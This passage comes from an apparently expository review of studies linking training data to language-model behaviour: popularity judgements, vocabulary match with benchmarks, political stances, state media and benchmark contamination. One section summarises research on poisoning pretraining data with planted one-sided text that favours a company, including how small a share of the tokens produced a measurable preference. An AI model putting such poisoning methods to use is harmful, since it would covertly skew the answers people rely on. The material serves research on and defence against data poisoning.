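Frequency can also affect judgements that no document states. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked two post-trained models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B, how popular various people, places, organisations, works of art and products are. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the models' pretraining, midtraining and long-document data and counted each name together with its unambiguous aliases. From 5,000 random entries of each type, they kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent, 2,000 in all.

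The models judged popularity in two ways. They gave each entry a score from 0 to 1,000, averaged over three attempts, and they chose the more popular of two entries. The researchers turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry i a strength s such that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

An entry with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. For comparison, the researchers used each entry's Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024. The table shows the average rank correlation of each measure with frequency in the training data.

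| Measure | All entries | Rarest 200 of each type | Most frequent 200 of each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 7B model, comparisons | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 32B model, comparisons | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The correlations across all entries are high partly because the sample leaves out entries of medium frequency. A model can get a high correlation by telling famous entries from obscure ones, even if it ranks the entries within each group badly. Within the groups, the 32-billion-parameter model's comparisons had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.51.

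Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements agree more closely with the training data than with Wikipedia page views, but their results don't establish this. They correlate every measure with training frequency and never correlate the judgements with page views. For people, the correlation with training frequency is 0.84 for the larger model's comparisons and 0.82 for page views. Given those figures, the correlation between the comparisons and page views could be anywhere from about 0.37 to almost 1, so the judgements might match page views better than they match the corpus.

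Even a clear result would not show how the model makes these judgements. It could rely on how often a name appeared in training, or reason from facts it learned in training, such as that a footballer won a World Cup. Names that are frequent in the corpus but little known to the public, or the reverse, would best distinguish these explanations.

### Matching the vocabulary of a test

All the comparisons so far take a finished model and look for patterns. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, instead trained models on different corpora with the same procedure, and asked how far simple word frequencies could predict their scores. They measured the match between a corpus and a benchmark by unigram cross-entropy:

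UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the corpus. If a benchmark contained only the words "ball" and "cost", and each made up one word in 1,024 of a corpus, the UCE would be 10 bits. In a corpus where each was one word in 4,096, it would be 12 bits. A lower value means a closer match.

The team trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters on up to four web corpora. For the largest models, each trained on 60 billion tokens from C4, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, ranking the three corpora by UCE gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on each of the eight benchmarks in the main comparison. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, matched the science questions best and produced the best scores on them. C4, an older corpus usually considered worse, was the best match for HellaSwag (choosing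 a sensible ending to a description) and produced the best scores on that benchmark.

These corpora differ in much more than vocabulary, so the team also varied the vocabulary within one corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM by how closely their words matched those of seven target benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, drawn from the whole corpus or from the best-matching 80, 60, 40 or 20 percent. Average accuracy on the targets rose each time the selection narrowed, by about 14 percentage points for each bit that the UCE fell. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, although their vocabulary overlaps heavily with that of the targets.

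The gains on FineWeb-Edu were smaller. Training a 3.33-billion-parameter model on the best-matching fifth raised its average score from 62.8 to 64.6 percent on the targets and from 44.9 to 45.6 percent on the other four.

To check whether documents with the right vocabulary also contained the test questions themselves, Kim and colleagues searched a sample of up to a million documents from each corpus for 13-grams from the benchmarks. On nine of the twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 percent of the items had a match in any corpus. The highest figure was 11 percent, for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions in FineWeb-Edu, but BoolQ supplies its passages with the questions, so a copy of a passage doesn't necessarily reveal the answer. Leaving the matched items out of the evaluation changed the gains by at most 0.05 percentage points. The team also removed matching documents from DCLM, repeated the selection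 and retrained the 1.34-billion-parameter model. Its gain was then 3.40 percentage points, compared with 4.13 originally.

Direct copies of test questions are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gain. However, a sample of a million documents can easily miss rare copies, and 13-grams do not detect reworded questions. The team also selected documents using word frequencies from the benchmarks, including their test items. The difference in UCE between selected and random documents stayed the same when the team measured it against the training items alone, but one could still expect such gains from knowing the test in advance.

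It is harder to decide whether the gain counts as reproduction. Documents that share a benchmark's words also tend to share its subjects and style, so a model trained on them may learn about everyday situations as well as the wording. The model did not clearly improve on the other four benchmarks, which suggests that what it learned was fairly narrow. Kim and colleagues propose paraphrasing the text to find out how much of the gain depends on the exact words. Vocabulary does not explain every score, since the UCE failed to predict which corpus would produce the better model on tests of grammar and arithmetic and on a benchmark in languages other than English.

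## Comparing the opinions in a corpus with the opinions of the model

To compare the opinions in a corpus with those of a model, researchers measure how far the documents and the model's answers each lean to one side of an issue. Ceron and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, which they chose to minimise the overlap in training data. Searching for exact phrases is of little use for studying opinions, because thousands of documents can support the same policy without sharing a sentence. Counting words is not much better, since supporters and opponents of a carbon tax use many of the same words.

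### Measuring the opinions in a corpus

They used reservoir sampling to draw 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They then removed text in other languages and had two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral including everything without political content. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, they kept that label, and if the two models gave opposite leanings, they used Gemma's.

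| Dataset | Stage | Documents | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino (Olmo 3) | Midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon) | Pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci, example responses (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
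| Dolci, response pairs (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and by the widest margin in the post-training data, which contain less political text overall.

These ratios depend on the classifier. On 2,923 human-labelled news articles, it recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Errors on neutral documents could also affect the ratios. About 39 percent of the test articles were neutral, compared with 94 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. If the classifier mislabelled 1 percent of Dolma 3's neutral documents, these errors would make up about a sixth of everything it called political. Another test used documents from Dolma but included no neutral ones, so it couldn't measure this error.

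A left or right label is too coarse to compare with a model's views on particular policies, so another model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified documents by whether they supported or opposed eight policy positions. Two people annotated 200 documents from Dolma to validate its labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), averaged about 0.65 and ranged from 0.48 on restrictive financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. The classifier's precision averaged 0.78, with a low of 0.69 on law and order, and its recall averaged 0.84. The test is small, since on one issue only 26 of the 200 documents expressed support or opposition.

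If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O).

This is 1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy, −1 if every one opposes it, and 0 if they are evenly split. The table applies the formula to the counts for two of the corpora.

| Policy position | RefinedWeb, support / oppose | Stance | The Pile, support / oppose | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
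| Expanded environmental protection | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society | 2,044 / 641 | 0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare state | 658 / 310 | 0.36 | 971 / 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | 0.21 | 792 / 559 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
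| Restrictive financial policy | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

The formula gives a short blog post the same weight as a whole book, although the model trains on far more tokens from the book.

### Measuring the opinions of a model

The 239 voting-advice statements, from seven European countries, and the method for questioning the models both come from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024). Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation, and a version that reverses the meaning without using "not". The researchers combined each version with 12 instructions, which vary in wording (one asks whether the model agrees or disagrees, for example) and in the order of the answer options. They sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers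 per statement.

The model's stance on a policy is the average of a × r over the statements relevant to that policy. The value of a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it, and r is the model's average response, from −1 for always disagreeing to 1 for always agreeing. A model that agrees with a proposal for free childcare in 80 percent of its answers and disagrees in the rest has an r of 0.6, which counts towards its support for the welfare state.

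The reversed versions help detect models that agree with everything. Such a model would accept the four versions that make the proposal and the two that reject it. If all six count equally, its r would be (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 instead of 1, so the reversed versions reduce the bias but don't remove it. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* applied a stricter rule, counting a statement only if the model's stance on it stayed consistent under repeated sampling, rewording, reversal and a change in the order of the options.

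Both scales run from −1 to 1, but the same score can mean different things. In a corpus, a stance of 0.4 means that 70 percent of the documents that take a side support the policy. A model could score 0.4 by agreeing with each relevant statement 70 percent of the time, as if drawing each answer from a mixture of opinions, or by always agreeing with 70 percent of the statements and always rejecting the rest, which looks more like a settled set of positions. Publishing the responses to each statement would let readers tell these two cases apart.

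A questionnaire may also miss how a model behaves in other tasks. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models expressed a positive opinion of atheism when asked directly, but tended to introduce a bias against it when improving people's posts. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice six models gave on contested questions. On public policy, three adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. In one of the most compliant cases, the researchers could still predict the model's own side from its internal activity with 88 percent accuracy. A correlation between a corpus and a model's questionnaire answers may therefore not extend to the slant of the model's advice.

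### A strong correlation from eight points

Ceron and colleagues correlated the eight stances of each model with the eight stances of its training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after training on example responses | Dolci, example responses | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
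| Olmo 3 after training on response pairs | Dolci, response pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Dolci, response pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The overall figure of 0.88 is the average of these seven rows, five of which come from Olmo 3. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant. Pythia gave many invalid answers, so its weak result may reflect its ability to answer a questionnaire more than its opinions.

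The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight points, one for each issue. The usual method converts r to z = arctanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For Falcon, z is 1.376 with a margin of 1.96/√5 = 0.877, which converts back to an interval for r of 0.46 to 0.98. Adding more policy issues would narrow this interval, but asking each question another thousand times wouldn't. The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 across Olmo 3's stages is also well within the margin of error, so we can't use it to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

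Correlation also ignores how strong opinions are. Halving the strength of all of a model's stances would leave its correlation with the corpus unchanged. The Olmo 3 base model's correlation with Dolma 3 is 0.92, even though base models gave rather weak and inconsistent answers in this study.

### Would another corpus fit as well?

Opinions correlate even more strongly between corpora than between the models and their data. The correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997, and the average across the six pairs of pretraining and midtraining corpora is 0.96. Corpora can contain similar opinions without sharing documents if they sample the same web.

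This limits what Falcon's correlation can show. If a model has a correlation of r with corpus A, and A has a correlation of s with corpus B, then the model's correlation with B must lie within

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

Falcon's stances have a correlation of r = 0.88 with those in RefinedWeb, and RefinedWeb's have a correlation of s = 0.997 with those in the Pile, so Falcon's correlation with the Pile must be between about 0.84 and 0.91. The Pile would therefore explain Falcon's stances about as well as RefinedWeb does, although Falcon did not train on the Pile.

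A cross-corpus comparison would correlate every model with every corpus. If each model learned its opinions from its own corpus in particular, it should match that corpus better than the others. To check whether a difference is larger than chance, researchers can use the Williams test, which compares two correlations that involve the same model:

t = (r₁ − r₂) √[(n − 1)(1 + s) / (2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − s)³/4)],

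K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − s² + 2r₁r₂s.

Here r₁ and r₂ are the model's correlations with the two corpora, s is the correlation between the corpora, and n is the number of issues. Suppose r₁ is 0.92, r₂ is 0.85 and s is 0.95. With eight issues, t is 1.29, below the 2.57 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. With 32 issues, the same correlations give a t of 3.10, which exceeds the new threshold of 2.05.

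The most useful issues for this comparison are those on which the corpora differ. Ceron and colleagues found that RefinedWeb and the Pile differ significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino in how strongly they lean to one side on open foreign policy and liberal economic policy. If the corpora shaped the models' opinions, Falcon and Pythia should differ from Olmo 3 in the same direction on these issues. But such a result could have other causes, because the models also differ in size, design and training procedure. Training one architecture on several corpora, as Kim and colleagues did in their study of vocabulary, would remove those differences.

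Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, had already made a partial comparison of this kind. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, for which a survey had recorded public opinion. One case concerned whether states can prohibit religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. They put each case to eight models 30 times, using six prompts.

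The study measured opinion in five open corpora by searching them with WIMBD for keywords that included the names of the parties to each case. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of a human annotator. In Dolma, the search returned between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Most of these documents probably discuss the rulings themselves, so the method may miss much of what the corpus contains about abortion or voting in general.

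The opinions of two versions of the first OLMo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with those in Dolma, their pretraining corpus. But six of the eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data are secret, had significant positive correlations with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, another web corpus. The opinions in the three corpora also correlated highly with one another. OLMo's match with Dolma is therefore weak evidence that its opinions came from Dolma in particular.

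The study offers better evidence that some models resemble web text more than they resemble the public. GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR significantly better than they matched the surveyed groups (Williams test). Llama 3 70B's correlation with RedPajama (0.53) was not significantly different from its correlation with Democratic respondents (0.48).

### Matching, exaggerated and absent stances

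Correlation doesn't show whether the model's opinions are as strong as the corpus's, so it helps to plot one against the other and fit a line. A slope of 1 through the origin means that the two match in strength as well as direction. For example, if 70 percent of the documents that take a side support a policy, the model agrees with the policy 70 percent of the time. One would expect this from a model that reproduces the mixture of opinions in its corpus, although a model with settled positions on individual statements could get the same score.

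A slope above 1 means the model's opinions are more one-sided than those in the corpus. If 70 percent of the documents support a policy and the model agrees 95 percent of the time, the model is not simply reproducing that mixture. Post-training may have strengthened the opinion. Dolci's example responses have significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. Alternatively, the wording of the question may resemble only part of the corpus, such as campaign websites, where the balance of opinion is different.

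If the corpus has a stance and the model has none, the model may have failed to learn that stance, may be unable to answer the questions consistently, or may have learned in post-training not to take sides. The second explanation probably applies to Pythia, which was roughly neutral on restrictive financial policy even though the Pile's documents oppose it by nearly three to one.

The most interesting case for generalisation is when a model expresses an opinion that its corpus lacks. The model might have applied a leaning from other issues to a new one. But the classifier may have missed relevant documents, or the opinion may come from post-training. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, larger models tended to support law and order, while all the corpora in the later study lean slightly against it. Those models were trained on different and mostly secret data, so we can't tell what caused the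 mismatch.

### Adding one kind of text

Work on state media and planted text goes beyond correlation by changing what models train on.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, first compared the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from an app that promotes official ideology. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long sequences of words with this material. Among documents that mention certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a lot of the text had spread to other sites.

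That finding matters for studies that identify state media by web address. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state-media articles in the open FineWeb corpora this way. They made up at most about 0.6 percent of English pages in any period, but 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur. Counting by address will miss copies on other sites, and it doesn't measure stance, since state outlets also publish weather reports and sports results. The study also showed that state media can shift a model's answers on territorial disputes, but it supplied articles to the model when it answered, so it did not test the effect of training on them.

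Waight and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by continuing to pretrain Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample from CulturaX without either kind of news. They then gave each model standard post-training in English and asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because the other state-controlled news covered the same events.

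This shows that such text can change a model's political answers, but not how much it contributed to any commercial model. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese, and the articles were added near the end of its training, when text tends to have a stronger effect.

The evidence from commercial models is indirect. They completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests that they had trained on those phrases. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, people judged the answer to the Chinese version of the question more favourable than the answer to the English version 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to be more favourable to the governments of countries with less press freedom when asked in the country's own language. State media could explain both patterns, but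 texts in two languages can differ in opinion for other reasons.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that text planted in public comments could reach the training data through about 0.13 percent of crawled web pages. They then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, with and without added passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus.

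When these passages made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the largest base model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 percent without them. Even at 0.001 percent, it did so in 63.7 percent of pairs. The test pairs were not in the training data, so the models had done more than memorise sentences, although the pairs closely resembled those used in training. Fine-tuning on ordinary assistant data reduced the effect of the 0.1 percent share on the largest model from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

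This is strong evidence that a small amount of one-sided text can cause a preference in a base model, but it is less informative about politics. The planted passages all agreed, and the models had almost no preference between the companies to begin with. Political documents in a web corpus contradict one another, so adding the same amount of one-sided text might have a much smaller effect.

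## Checking whether a benchmark score reflects answers seen in training

Test questions can enter a training corpus by accident. People discuss them on forums and copy them into code repositories, and web crawlers collect those pages. Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. It makes a benchmark score ambiguous, because the model may have remembered an answer instead of working it out.

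### The 13-gram check

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for runs of text that a test item shares with a training document. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open corpus, describes a typical procedure. The corpus's developers converted the benchmark questions to lower case, removed very common words and split the remaining text into 13-grams. They dropped 13-grams that came from standard exam instructions or also occurred in the practice questions published with a benchmark, then searched the training data for the others. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar search to delete matching text from Olmo 3's midtraining data. They concentrated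 on that stage because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

Checking for text shared between benchmarks and training data produces false positives. Two unrelated algebra questions can share a long run of words if both offer the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. When the Apertus developers matched their post-training data against benchmarks, they removed 17 percent of one multilingual dataset, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) attributes most of the removals to false positives.

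More seriously, the check misses reworded questions. One GSM8K question begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Yang and colleagues give a reworded version that begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and keeps all the numbers. The two versions share at most four words in a row, so a 13-gram search finds nothing. Yet when Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded test sets, its score on the original questions rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K and from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised its MMLU score to 80.9 percent.

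Reworded test questions also get into training data unintentionally. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, describes using string matching to remove problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, from a training set. The paper gives no strong guarantee that this worked, because people post rewordings online that are hard to detect. Language models used to write training data can also produce rewordings. In one dataset written by GPT-3.5, Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8 percent of the programming tasks in HumanEval.

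### Duplicates in content

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of benchmark test items and measured the effect of training on them. An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same content or solution as the test item but different wording. Under the study's criterion, learning to solve the training item must be enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem also counts. Soft contamination is training on semantic duplicates.

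For example, MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, asks for a function that finds the volume of a sphere. The researchers found a one-line C or C++ function in Dolma 3, called VolSphere, that applies the same formula. A search for shared wording would not connect the two. The function in the corpus is faulty, because dividing the whole numbers 4 and 3 gives 1 in those languages, but a model could still learn the formula from it.

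### How common semantic duplicates are

Embedding all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would have cost too much, so the researchers took a 1 percent sample of the pretraining and midtraining data, using reservoir sampling within each source, and added all the post-training data for the Instruct model. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text. They split it into chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens and computed an embedding for each chunk, which took two days on eight GPUs.

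For each test item, they calculated the cosine similarity with every chunk and kept the most similar 0.1 percent from each of the five datasets. From these they took either the 100 closest or 100 at random. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each candidate as a duplicate or not, and the more capable Gemini 3 Pro to check the ones Flash flagged.

To validate the first judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and had the model classify each pair ten times. It recognised at least 96 percent of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training item was a more general problem, it missed 30.4 percent of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 16.5 percent for MBPP. It also labelled up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicates as duplicates.

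The search found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9 percent of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the pretraining data and the judge misses some duplicates. But a problem counts as contaminated if a single one of its candidates is a duplicate, so even a low rate of false positives adds up. The judge mislabelled 4.5 percent of the unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. At that rate, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated candidates is

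1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ = 0.99.

The second judge should have caught many of these errors. The MBPP result doesn't depend on them, since the closest match was already a duplicate for about 90 percent of problems. For CodeForces, this was true of only 28.4 percent of problems, so the 75.9 percent figure relies on candidates further down the list. The judge made no errors on unrelated CodeForces pairs, but the validation set had only 23 of them, so the figure could be too high as well as too low.

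The researchers also sorted 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by type. About 27 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 percent of the MBPP pairs were restatements, paraphrases or translations, including translations into another programming language. The largest group was different problems that the same algorithm solves, at 63 percent for CodeForces and 43 percent for MBPP.

### What the filters missed

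Spiesberger and colleagues took the duplicates they had found and applied the filters that several developers have described. The most effective was GPT-4's 50-character rule, which removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. Olmo 3's own filter removed 5.8 and 0.1 percent, and all the methods together removed 10.9 and 0.6 percent. Low figures are to be expected, because the Olmo team had already filtered the midtraining data and because two problems that share only an algorithm have no common wording to match. Even so, these filters can't rule out soft contamination.

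Some developers now also compare meanings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar content. This is feasible for a small post-training set but much harder for trillions of tokens.

Checks can also miss verbatim copies. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of its puzzles word for word in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

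The model scored 18 percent on ZebraLogic after training on example responses, 28.4 percent after training on response pairs, and 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last increase to training on the test puzzles. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning on other problems could also have improved the model's reasoning. The model certainly did not learn all the answers, or it would have scored at least 49.5 percent. A better test would compare its accuracy on the puzzles in the training data with its accuracy on equally hard puzzles that were not in the data.

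### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates in a corpus doesn't show that they raised the model's score. To measure their effect, Spiesberger and colleagues used a split-half design. They divided a benchmark at random into two halves, fine-tuned the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both. The model has probably memorised answers if its score improves only on the half seen in training, but it has learned something that carries over to new items if its score improves on both.

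They also tested each model on a control benchmark, a separate test meant to measure a similar ability. Generalisation is shallow when a model improves on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

The model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked answers for it to learn from. The researchers made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark:

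- MuSR's murder mysteries are long stories with two suspects, which a program generates from a tree of clues about means, motive and opportunity. The researchers generated new stories from the same trees, or from trees with changes that do not affect the answer. The control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries.
- For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. The control was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
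- For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 reword the tasks and write alternative Python solutions. The control was HumanEval.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The scores before fine-tuning and after training on similar texts are for the benchmark without a seen half.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
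| | Semantic duplicates (most altered) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
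| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR shows the clearest gain on unseen items. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whichever kind of duplicate the model trained on, while the score on the control benchmark, TrueDetective, hardly changed. But Olmo 3 scores only 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24 percent, so the test may be too hard to show an improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend control benchmarks on which the model scores well above chance. The worked answers also contributed to the gain, since in a shorter run the scores reached about 87 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 as the teacher and about 82 percent with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

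On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped with both halves, but semantic duplicates made little difference. Combining all three kinds of alteration even lowered the score to about 28 percent. These results are hard to interpret because many of the "unseen" puzzles were already in the reinforcement learning data. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control because practice at logic puzzles is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of science.

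On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly raised the score on the seen half, while semantic duplicates raised the scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. The semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, so this was not shallow generalisation as the study defines it. The researchers had generated five alternative solutions for each problem, with a comment above every line of code, and this variety may have taught the model more about programming in general. Assuming the scores are independent, the gain on HumanEval is about 2.2 standard errors and the gain on the unseen half of MBPP is about 1.5. The evidence that learning spread beyond MBPP is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that it spread within MBPP.

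### Similar texts that are not duplicates

The gains might have come from training on related subjects rather than from the duplicates themselves. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data whose embeddings were closest to those of the benchmark items. This barely changed the scores on MuSR and MBPP and lowered the score on ZebraLogic. They conclude that topic similarity does not explain the gains.

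This is a reasonable test for MBPP, since the corpus contains many short programming tasks. It is a weaker test for MuSR, because the closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing like a MuSR problem among them.

It is also hard to credit duplicates for the gain on unseen items. When the model trains on duplicates of one half of MuSR, it sees no duplicates of the mysteries in the other half, only other puzzles of the same kind, and practice with those was evidently enough to produce the gain. Training on entirely new mysteries from the same generator would show whether duplicates of test items have any additional effect on the rest of the benchmark.

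### A realistic amount of contamination

A model fine-tuned only on duplicates gets far more of them than it would in ordinary training, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Among the MBPP candidates sampled from the top 0.1 percent by similarity, 40 percent were semantic duplicates. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.4 gives 0.0004, or 4 duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training examples.

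They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no natural duplicates of it in Olmo 3's data. They trained three base models on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's post-training data. In one version, they replaced 500 examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. In another, they replaced 500 with exact copies. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

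| Base model | Before training | No duplicates | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. All three differences are statistically significant. The base models started close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two suspects, so part of the gain may come from learning how to approach the task.

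The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. After five passes, the models trained with and without semantic duplicates did equally well on unseen items. About half of the later gap between them arose because the accuracy of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent.

The rate of duplication may also be higher than in real training data. Because every mystery in the seen half had four duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training examples, and the model was trained on each one ten times. If the same rate held for all 257 problems in MBPP's test set, and each training example duplicated only one of them, duplicates of MBPP would make up 10 percent of the training data. That might be possible in a post-training set with many short coding tasks, but it is very unlikely in a general web corpus. The experiment is therefore better evidence about duplicates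 concentrated in post-training data than about duplicates scattered through pretraining data.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

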